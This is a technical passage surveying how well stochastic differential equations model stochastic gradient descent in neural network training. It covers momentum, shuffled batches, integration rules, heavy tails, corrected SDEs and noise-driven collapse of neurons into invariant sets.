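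The physics of small particles leads to the same answer. *On Large Batch Training and Sharp Minima* (2021) models momentum SGD as a particle whose noise depends on its position but whose friction is constant at (1 − β)/√γ. The learning rate in the usual form of the algorithm is γ, which equals η(1 − β) here. When friction is constant, the zero-mass limit of Volpe and Wehr follows the Itô rule.

Algebra also shows this. The shifted weights yₖ = θₖ − ηβmₖ/(1 − β) change by exactly −ηĝₖ at each step. This is a plain SGD step, except that the gradient is evaluated at θₖ, a short distance from yₖ.

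Wang and colleagues prove that SGD with and without momentum have nearly the same distribution for a number of steps proportional to 1/η. Along a manifold of minima, the two follow the same dynamics for a number of steps proportional to 1/η². With β = 0.9 and constant noise, momentum reduces the variance of a single step to 1/19 of its value under plain SGD. But successive steps are correlated, so over a run of any length, the accumulated variance is lower than plain SGD's by less than the variance of ten plain SGD steps.

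Their error bound for the shorter horizon is proportional to √(η/(1 − β)), which equals 1 for η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, so the theorem guarantees little at such settings. Wang and colleagues found little benefit from momentum when they trained image classifiers on ImageNet with small and medium batches, or when they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large. Momentum helped with large batches and high learning rates, because plain SGD could become unstable.

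### Shuffled data

Independent batches are a convenient assumption that common practice violates. Most programs shuffle the data and use every example once per pass, or epoch, before shuffling again. If the weights barely move during an epoch, the gradient noise over that epoch must add up to zero, so a push in one direction makes later pushes in the other direction more likely. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the exact correlation between the noise at two steps that are h apart, with M batches per epoch:

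−(M − h) / (M(M − 1)), for h from 1 to M

With 1,000 batches per epoch, the correlation between neighbouring steps is only −0.001. But the correlations with all earlier and later steps add up to −1, which cancels the noise of the step itself. The correlations Kühn and Rosenow measured over 20,000 training steps closely matched the formula.

The cancellation greatly reduces wandering in flat directions but hardly matters in steep ones, where the slope of the loss undoes each kick long before the epoch ends. Below a certain curvature, the variance of the weights falls in proportion to the curvature, whereas independent noise would keep it constant. Kühn and Rosenow calculate that this lowers the fluctuations of the loss by 62% for a small image network, across the 5,000 directions of highest curvature. An SDE with independent noise thus overstates diffusion in the flat directions, where Wentworth's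 term is most likely to matter.

Kühn and Rosenow assume noise that does not depend on the weights, which rules out any noise-induced drift. To see what shuffling does to that drift, take two examples with gradients s(w) and −s(w), so that the loss is level, and use each once per epoch. The first step moves the weight by −ηs(w). The second step goes back, but with the value of s at the new weight:

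ηs(w − ηs) ≈ ηs − η²ss′

The net displacement is −η²ss′ in either order, so the weight moves towards low noise in every epoch. The epoch lasts 2η and D is ηs²/2, so the speed is D′/2, half of Wentworth's term. With more batches per epoch, averaging over the possible orders gives the same speed, as long as the weights barely move within an epoch. Independent draws produce no such motion, because SGD sometimes picks the same example twice in a row, and those pairs of steps contribute an equal shift towards high noise. So Wentworth's conclusion holds for average motion with shuffled data, although the derivation assumed independent draws.

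### The choice of coordinates

Both the density and the average motion depend on the variable used to describe the weight. Suppose w moves on a level loss between walls at 1 and 4, under the Itô rule, with noise strength σ = w. Its density is proportional to 1/w², so it peaks at w = 1, where the noise is weakest. The same runs have a uniform density when described by z = −1/w. Away from the walls, ln w has an average drift of −½, even though w has no average drift.

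The probability that w lies between 1 and 2 is two thirds in all three descriptions. Claims about how often training ends in a given region therefore do not depend on the coordinates, whereas claims about where the density peaks do. (Running SGD on z instead of w would be a different algorithm, with different gradients and different noise.)

### A second model, built on probability currents

A later forum post approached the problem through the flow of probability for a single weight W, with average gradient G, gradient variance S² and learning rate T. Its author treated the noise strength as a kind of heat capacity and borrowed the flow from the theory of heat conduction:

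J = −½T²S (Sp)′ − TGp

Apart from the unit of time, the first term is the Stratonovich flow, −√D(√D p)′. When the loss is constant, this flow gives a long-run density proportional to 1/S, while plain SGD with independent batches gives one proportional to 1/S².

The post's main result does not depend on this choice, because the loss enters the long-run density through the factor exp(−∫2G/(TS²) dW), which is the same under every rule. If one valley is twice as wide as another but equally deep and otherwise the same shape, its gradients are half as large and its gradient variance is a quarter as large. The exponent is then four times as large over twice the distance, so the density is far more concentrated at the bottom of the wide valley. This preference comes from the weaker noise in wide valleys and would exist even if the noise were constant within each valley. Yang and colleagues also derive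 a preference for flatter valleys from a Fokker-Planck model whose diffusion matrix is proportional to the Hessian.

The numerical checks had mixed results. Without noise, the predicted average closely followed a simulation of 1,000 weights. With constant noise, the predicted spread also looked right. Neither test could detect a wrong integration rule, because the rules differ only when the noise varies. A third test used varying noise, with gradients 1.2W − 2 and 0.8W − 2 and a learning rate of 0.5. As expected, the density moved towards the minimum without collapsing onto it, but the post describes this only qualitatively. The post also gives the gradient variance as 0.4W², but the variance of these two gradients is 0.04W².

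The calculation became unstable on the loss that the author originally set out to explain. That loss has a minimum where the gradients of both examples are zero, so S² is also zero there and the formula for the long-run density fails. High learning rates also caused problems, because the gradient can change substantially within a single step.

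## Where the continuous-time model fails for a single weight

SGD uses one gradient for a whole step, whereas an SDE updates the gradient continuously. In a valley of curvature λ without noise, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. Over the same time, the continuous equation multiplies it by exp(−ηλ). With ηλ = 0.1, the two factors are 0.900 and 0.905. With ηλ = 2.1, they are −1.1 and 0.12, so gradient descent overshoots the minimum by more at every step, while the continuous solution converges to it.

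### What the theorems guarantee

The approximation theorem of Li, Tai and E is compatible with this failure. They call an SDE a weak approximation of order α if every smooth quantity g that grows no faster than a polynomial satisfies

|E g(θₖ) − E g(X(kη))| ≤ K η^α, for all k up to T/η

Here X is the solution of the SDE and T is a fixed length of training time. The approximation is "weak" because it compares averages over runs rather than individual paths, so the noise in a single SGD step need not be Gaussian.

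The proof replaces SGD steps with stretches of the SDE, one at a time. For the standard SDE, each replacement changes the average of g by an amount of order η². There are T/η replacements, so the total error is of order η. The constant K depends on g, on T, on the number of weights and on how abruptly the gradients change, but Li, Tai and E do not estimate how strongly. K can grow exponentially with T, so the theorem does not cover long-run densities, which require T to go to infinity at a fixed η. The theorem also gives only how fast the error falls as η shrinks, not its size at a particular learning rate.

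A first-order guarantee is also weak, because at a fixed batch size the noise term of the SDE changes averages only by an amount of order η. Smooth gradient descent with no noise is therefore also a first-order approximation of SGD. *On the Interaction of Batch Noise, Adaptivity, and Compression, under (L₀,L₁)-Smoothness* (2025) proves the same first-order guarantee for a family of SDEs. In a valley, the variance of a weight is proportional to η, so a first-order guarantee permits an error as large as the variance. Li, Tai and E reach second order by adding (η/4)|∇L|² to the loss in the drift, which gives a simple version of the modified loss.

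### Tests on image classifiers

Simulating the SDE of a deep network directly would take the full gradient and the noise covariance at a great many tiny steps. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a cheaper way, which they call SVAG (stochastic variance amplified gradient). Each step draws two independent batches and combines their gradients:

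½(1 + √(2l − 1)) ĝ₁ + ½(1 − √(2l − 1)) ĝ₂

The weights then move by η/l times this combination. The two coefficients add up to 1, so the average gradient stays the same. Their squares add up to l, so the covariance is l times as large. For l = 8, the coefficients are about 2.44 and −1.44. Over l of these short steps, the noise adds as much variance as in one step of SGD, but the gradient can change after each one. SVAG with l = 1 is plain SGD. Li, Malladi and Arora prove that SVAG approaches the SDE as l grows, with an error of order 1/l, at any fixed learning rate.

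One experiment used a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, SVAG's accuracy curves for l between 1 and 32 were nearly the same. Multiplying both settings by eight, to 1024 and 6.4, leaves η/B at 0.00625, so the SDE is the same and predicts the same behaviour. But at these settings SVAG's curve converged to a different one from SGD's as l grew, so the SDE no longer described SGD.

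Li, Malladi and Arora also derived a condition for detecting such a failure in advance. It applies to networks with normalisation layers, whose output does not depend on the overall scale of the weights, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector. By Pythagoras, each SGD step adds η²|ĝ|² to the squared length of the weights, or η²(|∇L|² + tr C) on average. In the SDE only the tr C part contributes, because the square of a steady displacement vanishes over very short times. Weight decay, a constant shrinking of the weights, balances this growth in the long run, so the equilibrium weight lengths under SGD and the SDE differ noticeably once |∇L|² is comparable to tr C.

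Their theorem compares three equilibrium quantities: the squared length of the weights, the squared length of the full gradient (|∇L|²), and the total noise variance (tr C). For SGD and the SDE to agree on all three within a factor of c, the ratio of tr C to |∇L|² must be at least 1/(c² − 1). With c = √2, a value that worked well in their experiments, the noise variance must be at least as large as the squared gradient. Meeting this condition does not prove that the SDE is accurate, but a similar condition, measured in a single small-batch run, predicted fairly well the batch size at which raising η and B together stopped working.

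*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) extends SVAG to optimisers such as Adam. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) objects that two algorithms that share an SDE may behave alike even if the SDE is wrong for both, and that SVAG never integrates the SDE's drift and diffusion. This objection is fair for any single value of l, but it is weaker when the curves stop changing as l grows, since SVAG provably approaches the SDE. However, the curves show accuracy, and two processes can have the same accuracy while the variance of individual weights differs a good deal.

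### A valley with random curvature

Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, analyse a one-weight model that one can solve exactly. Each batch has the loss Gθ + ½Hθ². The slope G has mean zero and variance d, and the curvature H has mean λ and variance Γ. Both are Gaussian, independent of each other and new at every step. The average loss is ½λθ², and the batch gradient G + Hθ has variance

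C = d + Γθ²

The noise is therefore weakest at the minimum and grows on both sides. An SGD step gives θₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηH)θₖ − ηG. Squaring this and averaging over G and H yields

E θₖ₊₁² = [(1 − ηλ)² + η²Γ] E θₖ² + η²d

If the bracket is below 1, the second moment converges. The mean goes to zero, so the limit is the long-run variance:

V = ηd / (2λ − ηλ² − ηΓ) for SGD

The SDE for the same valley is dθ = −λθ dt + √(η(d + Γθ²)) dW. Its second moment changes at the rate −2λ E θ² + η(d + Γ E θ²), and setting this to zero gives

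V = ηd / (2λ − ηΓ) for the SDE

The missing ηλ² comes from the squared average step, which the SDE also leaves out of the weight growth in normalised networks.

For λ = 1 and Γ = 3.2, the variance at η = 0.1 is 0.063d under SGD and 0.060d under the SDE, which is close enough for most purposes. At η = 0.5, the SDE predicts a variance of 1.25d. The bracket for SGD is 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05, so each step multiplies the second moment by 1.05 and adds η²d. Starting from the minimum, the second moment passes 1.25d at the fifth step and reaches about 650d after a hundred. At these values of λ and η, the SDE predicts a finite variance for every Γ between 3 and 4, but the variance under SGD grows without bound.

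Schmid and Murray express the same limit in terms of batch size. If the curvature varies across single examples with variance κλ², then Γ = κλ²/B, and the variance stays finite only for curvatures below

2 / (η(1 + κ/B))

With κ = 4, the limit is 1.97/η for batches of 256 but only 1.33/η for batches of 8. A valley that is stable under full-batch gradient descent can thus have infinite variance under SGD. (Away from an exact fit there is a further correction from the third derivative of the loss, but it changed the limit by less than 1% in the network they tested.)

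### Heavy tails from Gaussian draws

For a single weight, zero probability flow means p′/p = −(λθ + D′)/D, with D = ηC/2. Since C′ = 2Γθ, one can write the restoring force λθ as λC′/(2Γ). Both terms are then multiples of C′/C, and integration gives the long-run density of the SDE:

p ∝ C^(−1−λ/(ηΓ)) = (d + Γθ²)^(−1−λ/(ηΓ))

The factor 1/C is the density of the Itô walker between walls, and the remaining power of C comes from the slope of the valley. If Γ were zero, the density would be Gaussian, but for any positive Γ it falls only as a power of the distance. For large x, the probability of a displacement larger than x is proportional to x^(−a), with a = 1 + 2λ/(ηΓ). In the example a = 2.25, so making x ten times larger reduces this probability only by a factor of about 180. The variance is finite only if a is above 2, which is again the condition ηΓ < 2λ.

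These heavy tails arise even though G and H are Gaussian. Each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηH, and in the example the absolute value of this factor exceeds 1 about a third of the time. The probability of a long run of such steps falls exponentially with its length, but the displacement grows exponentially over the run, and together these effects produce a power law. For SGD itself, the tail exponent is the positive number a at which the average of |1 − ηH|^a equals 1. In the example it is 1.87, slightly too small for a finite variance, which requires an exponent above 2.

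### Typical runs

Most runs can converge even when the variance is infinite. Suppose d = 0, so that every batch has zero gradient at θ = 0. The displacement after k steps is then the initial displacement times k independent factors 1 − ηH, so the logarithm of its size changes by a sum of k independent terms log|1 − ηH|. By the law of large numbers, this sum is close to k times the average of log|1 − ηH| when k is large. If that average is negative, almost every run converges to the minimum.

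In the example the average is −0.60. In a typical run, the displacement therefore shrinks to 0.55 of its previous value at each step, while the mean square over all runs grows by 5%. After 50 steps, the typical displacement is about 10⁻¹³ of the initial one, but the mean square has grown elevenfold. This growth comes from runs so rare that no simulation would include one. When d is positive, a typical run keeps fluctuating near the minimum, with occasional large excursions.

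Schmid and Murray note that the curvature at which typical runs diverge is about as far above 2/η as the variance limit is below it. Where training settles between the two limits is an open question. In a real network, a large excursion can carry the weights out of the region where the loss is quadratic and into another valley. Which valleys SGD leaves may therefore depend on rare events, and the SDE's estimates of their probability can be badly wrong.

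### Confined and spreading directions

Near a minimum of a network with many weights, one can treat each eigenvector of the average Hessian roughly as a separate weight. Ignashin and colleagues assume that the noise variance d along an eigenvector of curvature λ is γ(λ + ε), where γ is the same in all directions and ε is small. In steep directions, the curvature cancels from the long-run variance ηd/(2λ), leaving about ηγ/2 in each. In a nearly flat direction, the average gradient is almost zero, so the variance keeps growing by about η²γ(λ + ε) per step. The variance takes around 1/(2ηλ) steps to level off. At η = 0.01, that is 5 steps for a curvature of 10 and 50,000 steps for a curvature of 0.001.

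The first test used a very small language model trained on Shakespeare, for which the exact Hessian could be computed, and found the predicted split between confined and spreading directions. The second test used a language model with 6.6 million weights and the WikiText-2 data set. Fifty independent runs started from one point, and the variance along the 20 steepest directions was measured at learning rates of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. The value of γ fitted at the lowest rate was also used for the other two.

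The plateau hardly depended on the curvature and rose in proportion to the learning rate. The SDE underestimated the plateau by more at higher learning rates, while the discrete formula still fit. A clear separation between the two kinds of direction was also reported in vision models.

The evidence is stronger for the steep directions than for the flat ones, which the larger test did not measure. Ignashin and colleagues also drew every batch independently, so their results do not include the shuffling effect that Kühn and Rosenow measured, which would slow the spreading along flat directions.

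### Repairing the equation

Ignashin and colleagues propose a corrected SDE in which C + |L′|² replaces C in the noise term. In the random-curvature valley, this gives exactly the right long-run variance and the right condition for it to be finite. But the added term treats deterministic motion as noise. When a group of runs moves by a distance s without spreading, its density changes from p to p − sp′ + ½s²p″ + …, and the ½s²p″ term has the same form as diffusion. In an SDE, such a term produces actual random motion, even when the SDE models full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness.

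The second-order SDE of Li, Tai and E moves the prediction in the wrong direction. Its extra penalty makes the valley steeper, which changes the variance to ηd/(2λ + ηλ² − ηΓ). The ηλ² term has the wrong sign, so in the example the predicted variance falls to 0.56d, which is further from the true value than the simpler equation's prediction. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the error shrinks like η².

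A more thorough repair comes from Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Hessian-Aware Stochastic Differential Equation for Modelling SGD*. For one weight in a quadratic valley, they replace the drift −λθ by θ log(1 − ηλ)/η, which multiplies the displacement by exactly 1 − ηλ in a time η. They adjust the noise as well. The drift of an SDE begins to shrink a random kick immediately, whereas in SGD the kick keeps its full size until the next step, so the SDE needs stronger noise to end up with the same variance:

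ηC becomes −2C log(1 − ηλ) / (2λ − ηλ²)

In one experiment, SGD started in a valley of curvature 1, next to a deeper and wider one, with a learning rate of 0.999. SGD and the Hessian-aware SDE both moved to the deeper valley. An SDE with the corrected drift but the usual noise stayed in the first valley.

Li, Shen and colleagues prove that their equation reproduces the distribution of SGD exactly on quadratic losses with constant noise, provided that the noise and the Hessian share their eigenvectors or the learning rate is small. Once ηλ exceeds 1, the equation contains the logarithm of a negative number and needs complex numbers. For convex losses over a fixed time, its error is of order η² whatever the curvature, compared with ηλ for the standard SDE and η²λ² for the second-order one, where λ now denotes the largest curvature. They also show that one cannot simply continue to higher orders,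 because from the third order on, an SDE's drift and diffusion cannot together match all the required terms.

The table shows the results of the four equations for the example with λ = 1, η = 0.5 and Γ = 3.2. The two columns of growth factors are for d = 0, and the other two are for positive d.

| Model | Growth of mean square per step | Long-run variance | Tail exponent | Typical growth of displacement per step |
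|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.05 | infinite | 1.87 | 0.55 |
| Standard SDE | 0.82 | 1.25d | 2.25 | 0.41 |
| Second-order SDE | 0.64 | 0.56d | 2.56 | 0.36 |
| Corrected SDE | 1.05 | infinite | 1.95 | 0.36 |
| Hessian-aware SDE | 1.10 | infinite | 1.94 | 0.24 |

The corrected and Hessian-aware equations get the variance right and the tails nearly right. Yet they describe a typical run less accurately than the standard SDE does. (The exactness proof for the Hessian-aware equation does not cover this case, because the noise here varies with the weight.)

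Schmid and Murray derive equations for the mean and covariance of the weights directly from the discrete step, without an SDE. In a small classifier of handwritten zeros and ones, these equations predicted the total variance to within 10% at low and moderate noise. In their equations, the average weights descend the loss plus ½ tr(VH), where V is the covariance of the weights and H the average Hessian, so fluctuations across a valley push the weights along it towards lower curvature. With constant noise, the standard SDE gives only a fraction 1 − ηλ/2 of the true variance. At ηλ = 1, it therefore predicts half the true variance and half the resulting push towards lower curvature.

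*Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) grants that SDEs can break down at high learning rates, but doubts that going beyond the order needed for curvature effects would add much. It cites experiments in which SDEs closely tracked their optimisers on architectures ranging from simple networks to vision transformers. That may well be enough for training curves, but it is less reassuring for steep valleys near the edge of stability, where the standard SDE predicts a finite variance for the toy model when none exists.

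### Is gradient noise Gaussian?

Starting in 2019, Simsekli and colleagues argued that gradient noise is itself heavy-tailed, meaning that rare batches have enormous gradients. Some theorists then replaced Brownian motion with Lévy processes, which can make sudden jumps. Li, Malladi and Arora proved that the original measurement method could classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* also argues that the noise is Gaussian. It reports that the noise has finite variance and uses the Berry-Esseen theorem, which bounds how far an average of independent terms can be from Gaussian. With finite data and fixed weights, a batch gradient can take only finitely many values, so its variance is finite and the noise can resemble a power law only over a limited range.

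Li, Malladi and Arora also tested whether the shape of the noise distribution matters. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with SGD and another with the full gradient plus Gaussian noise of the same covariance. SGD reached a test accuracy of 89.4% and the Gaussian version reached 89.3%, while the full gradient without noise reached 75.5%. In this setting, the covariance of the noise accounted for nearly all of its benefit. The experiment used batches of 125, however, and averaging over two or three examples does much less to make the noise Gaussian.

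Heavy tails in the weights don't require heavy-tailed noise, since the toy model produces them from Gaussian draws. In *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024) prove that for a linear model that cannot fit its data exactly, the SDE has no heavy tails at any finite time. They appear only in the limit of infinite time, and how heavy they are depends on the step size. Schmid and Murray saw signs of such tails much sooner. In their digit classifier, the distribution of losses across runs became heavy-tailed within 50 steps at small batch sizes, and their variance predictions failed when this happened. Their networks had at most a few thousand weights, so it is unclear how often this happens in large networks.

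### When to trust a prediction from the SDE

- The product ηλ is small in every direction that affects the prediction. With constant noise, the SDE understates the variance by 5% at ηλ = 0.1 and by 50% at ηλ = 1.
- The curvature varies little enough between batches that ηλ² is much smaller than 2λ − ηΓ.
- In a network with normalisation layers, the total variance of the batch gradient exceeds the squared length of the full gradient.
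- The prediction covers a fixed stretch of training, or a calculation with discrete steps confirms its long-run part.
- The predicted quantity does not depend on rare runs, as a mean square can when the tails are heavy.
- The batches are independent draws, or shuffling makes no difference to the quantity in question.
- Where a simulation is affordable, the predicted quantity barely changes between SGD and SVAG as l grows.

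## Neurons that gradient noise drives to zero

Gradient noise vanishes where a network fits every example exactly, but it also vanishes at some points where the network fits badly. In the two-weight network, which outputs uvx, one such point is u = v = 0. The gradient for u is proportional to v, and vice versa, so both gradients are zero there for every example and SGD cannot leave. The point is a saddle, because the loss falls if u and v grow together, but a drift towards low noise could still pull the weights into it and leave a neuron that contributes nothing to the output.

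Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, worked out when this happens and looked for it in image classifiers.

### Weights that SGD cannot leave

A set of weights is invariant if SGD that starts inside it stays inside, whatever the learning rate, batch size or choice of batches. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of invariant set that occur in most networks.

In one kind, a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. If the activation function is zero at zero, as ReLU, GELU and tanh are, the neuron's output is zero, so its outgoing weights receive no gradient. Its incoming weights receive none either, because changing them has no effect on the network's output while the outgoing weights are zero.

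In the other kind of invariant set, two neurons in the same layer have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Each training example then changes both neurons' parameters by the same amount, so they remain identical, and a network with one neuron fewer could compute the same function. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons has 1,024 invariant sets in which a neuron has vanished and 261,632 in which two neurons are identical.

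Both kinds come from symmetry. Swapping two neurons does not change the network's output, so if the two are identical, every training example gives them the same gradient and they stay identical. For vanished neurons, the similar symmetry is flipping the sign of all the neuron's weights.

SGD rarely lands exactly on an invariant set, but it can keep getting closer to one. Chen and colleagues call a set attractive if a run that starts close enough to it will, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, stay close forever. Approaching such a set generally changes the input-output function, unlike sliding along the curve uv = 1.

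### A weight that settles on top of a hill

Chen and colleagues illustrate collapse with a single weight θ and the loss ¼(θ² − μ)². It has two minima, at θ = ±√μ, with a hill between them at θ = 0. The noise is proportional to θ, so the hilltop is an invariant set:

dθ = (μθ − θ³) dt + ζθ dW

For SGD, ζ² is proportional to η/B. A run that starts at a positive θ stays positive, so one can follow its logarithm z = ln θ. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives dz = dθ/θ − (dθ)²/(2θ²). Ordinary calculus drops the last term, but here (dθ)² averages ζ²θ² dt, which is as large as the drift. The result is

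dz = (μ − ζ²/2 − θ²) dt + ζ dW

The term −ζ²/2 arises because equal proportional gains and losses do not cancel. A 10% increase followed by a 10% decrease leaves the weight at 99% of its original value.

Near the hilltop, θ² is negligible, and ln θ changes at an average rate of μ − ζ²/2. If ζ² exceeds 2μ, a typical run approaches zero exponentially, even though the loss decreases away from zero. The average of θ across runs still grows at first, at a rate of μ, just as the average size of the noisy population grows under the Itô rule while a typical population dies out.

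The noise in z has constant strength, so the long-run density of z is a Boltzmann distribution. Converting it back to θ introduces a factor 1/θ, which gives

p(θ) ∝ |θ|^(2μ/ζ² − 2) exp(−θ²/ζ²)

Chen and colleagues' printed potential for this example appears to contain a slip. It multiplies log θ by 2μ/ζ² − 2, but the derivation gives μ − ζ². For μ = 1 and ζ = 0.5, the printed version would put the peaks at ±2.45, far outside the wells. But their collapse threshold is correct, and the density of θ² in their appendix agrees with the formula above.

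The density peaks where θ² = μ − ζ². With μ = 1, the minima are at ±1, but the peaks are at ±0.87 for ζ = 0.5 and merge at zero for ζ = 1. The weight is then most likely to be at the top of the hill between the minima, though it still fluctuates. Once ζ² reaches 2, the area under the density curve near zero becomes infinite, and all the probability concentrates at θ = 0. In simulations with μ = 1.5, Chen and colleagues found that the share of runs within 10⁻¹⁵ of zero rose suddenly at the predicted noise level.

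### The same hill under the Stratonovich rule

Suppose the same equation follows the Stratonovich rule. Its noise-induced drift is +ζ²θ/2, which exactly cancels the −ζ²/2 in the equation for ln θ:

dz = (μ − θ²) dt + ζ dW

The exponent of |θ| in the density rises from 2μ/ζ² − 2 to 2μ/ζ² − 1. For any positive μ, the new exponent is above −1, so the area under the curve stays finite and no collapse occurs.

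| Noise, for μ = 1 | Itô | Stratonovich |
|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.5 | peaks at ±0.87 | peaks at ±0.94 |
| ζ = 1 | one peak, at 0 | peaks at ±0.71 |
| ζ = 2 | every run converges to 0 | highest at 0, but spread out |

At ζ = 2 the Stratonovich density also rises steeply near zero, but runs that come close to zero keep moving away again. The average of θ² under the Stratonovich rule stays at μ however strong the noise is, whereas under the Itô rule it is μ − ζ²/2, which falls to zero at the collapse.

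The loss and the noise strength are the same in both columns, so only the integration rule determines whether the weight collapses to zero. For a rule between the two, collapse requires ζ²(½ − α) > μ. A system with α = 0.37, the highest value in the first series of Pesce and colleagues' circuit experiments, would need almost four times the ζ² that an Itô system needs. SGD follows the Itô rule, which has the lowest threshold for collapse in this range.

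For any smooth loss and diffusion in one dimension, with an invariant point at zero, Chen and colleagues prove that the point attracts SGD's SDE if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and repels it if the sum is negative. Noise can therefore hold a weight on a hill whose curvature is no more negative than −½D″(0). A higher learning rate or a smaller batch can hold it on a steeper hill.

### SGD at a local maximum

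Collapse requires strong noise, and the SDE is least reliable when noise is strong. But *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) had already proved, without the SDE, that SGD itself can converge to a maximum. In one version of its example, each batch has the loss ½xw², where x is 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average curvature is −½, so w = 0 is a maximum. At a learning rate of 1, each step multiplies w by either 0 or 3. After ten steps, on average only one run in 1,024 still has a nonzero w, which has grown 59,049-fold. Almost every run is therefore exactly at the maximum, even though the average of w across runs has grown by a factor of about 58.

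For other learning rates, SGD converges to the maximum if the average of log|1 − ηx| is negative. This is the same criterion as for typical runs in the valley with random curvature, and it also applies when the average curvature is negative. In this example, the average of the logarithm is negative for learning rates between 0.5 and 1.28. Below that range SGD escapes down the slope, and above it the steps are so large that SGD diverges. The SDE predicts a lower limit of 0.44 and no upper limit.

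Ziyin and colleagues then added a term w⁴/4, which creates two minima at ±0.71. They started 2,000 runs at a learning rate of 0.8, many of them close to a minimum, but none settled in either minimum.

They also trained a network with one hidden neuron, f = w₂(w₁x)², on the input 1 with the contradictory answers −1 and 2. At a learning rate of 0.001, the runs reached the valley of global minima, where the loss is 2.25. At 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at the saddle w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the loss is 2.5. Noise that persists at zero, such as noise a programmer adds to every gradient, prevents complete collapse. In their continuous-time analysis, this noise turns the spike at zero into a peak of finite width.

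Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained another one-neuron network with a saddle at zero and two minima, whose largest curvatures were 7.7 and 3.0. As the learning rate rose, runs that started in the sharper minimum went to the saddle instead of the flatter minimum, so a preference for flatter minima does not explain this kind of selection.

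### When a single neuron dies

For a neuron with the output w₂σ(w₁x), Chen and colleagues derived a condition in terms of the data. They add fresh label noise of variance ε² during training and measure the signal by the slope of the best straight line through the origin. Both weights collapse to zero if

σ′(0) η ε²/2 > |Σ xᵢyᵢ| / Σ xᵢ²

Close to zero, w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ each behave like the weight on the hill. A positive slope in the data pushes the sum away from zero, and a negative slope pushes the difference away. Both must shrink for the neuron to die, so the condition depends on the absolute value of the slope. With tanh units (σ′(0) = 1), a learning rate of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, the neuron dies if that absolute value is below 0.05. In a linear student network, a similar threshold determines which features survive.

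Ziyin and colleagues give the exact condition for discrete steps. In the two-weight network near u = v = 0, a step multiplies u + v by 1 + ηh and u − v by 1 − ηh, where h is the batch average of xy. Suppose the input is always 1 and the answers are −2 and 4, so the loss is lowest at uv = 1. At η = 0.3 and a batch size of one, u + v changes by a factor of 0.4 or 2.2. The geometric mean of these factors is 0.94, so u + v typically shrinks by 6% per step. Since u − v shrinks faster, both weights go to zero. With independent batches of two, the possible factors for u + v are 0.4, 1.3 and 2.2, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. Now u + v typically grows by 10% per step, so the weights move away from zero.

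In this small network, collapse requires examples whose gradients have opposite signs. With the consistent data set (answers 1 and 2 for inputs 1 and 2), h is always positive, so every step near zero increases u + v, and no learning rate can make the saddle attractive.

Results on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, fit this picture. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, analysed an SDE for such networks with data from a linear teacher. Without label noise, the strength of each learned feature had the same final distribution as under smooth gradient descent. Gradient noise slowed the learning of features but did not change their order. (Their derivation assumes that the layers are balanced and aligned with the teacher's features, though experiments without these assumptions agreed qualitatively.)

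At the other extreme, *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) studied labels that are pure noise. These labels carry no signal to oppose the noise, so even weak noise should cause collapse. For one simple type of data, the paper proves that the output dies at a low learning rate and the whole hidden layer dies at a learning rate of 1 or more. On images of handwritten digits, the hidden neurons died at a learning rate much lower than 1.

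### Counting neurons in VGG-16 and ResNet-18

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. They replaced ReLU with the smoother GELU because ReLU's rescaling symmetry might create larger invariant sets that are harder to detect.

After training, they first removed vanishing neurons, which they defined as those whose incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest norm in the layer. They then grouped the remaining neurons by the distance

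2|wᵢ − wⱼ|² / (|wᵢ|² + |wⱼ|²)

where w contains all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Identical neurons have a distance of 0, while unrelated ones in a large layer have a distance of about 2. Neurons closer than 0.1 counted as one. The paper also describes this cutoff as a difference of 10% of the norm, but because the distance is squared, 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about 32%. Either cutoff is strict for vectors with thousands of entries, since unrelated neurons would almost never meet it by chance.

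Some layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons. Chen and colleagues sorted the neurons by their incoming weights alone, and the same clusters appeared in the outgoing weights, as they must if the network is approaching the invariant sets. In these layers, the distribution of distances between neurons developed a second peak near zero during training. In other layers, the distances stayed close to 2.

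Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons after 100,000 steps. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons dropped sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the channels double from 256 to 512. In ResNet-18, the share alternated from layer to layer, perhaps because residual connections, which add one layer's output to a later layer's, make the conditions for an invariant set stricter. More label noise also reduced the number of independent neurons.

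According to the theory, a smaller batch should act like a higher learning rate, but the number of independent neurons changed irregularly with batch size when the learning rate was fixed at 0.02. Chen and colleagues suggest that shuffling or the random transformations of the training images may be the cause.

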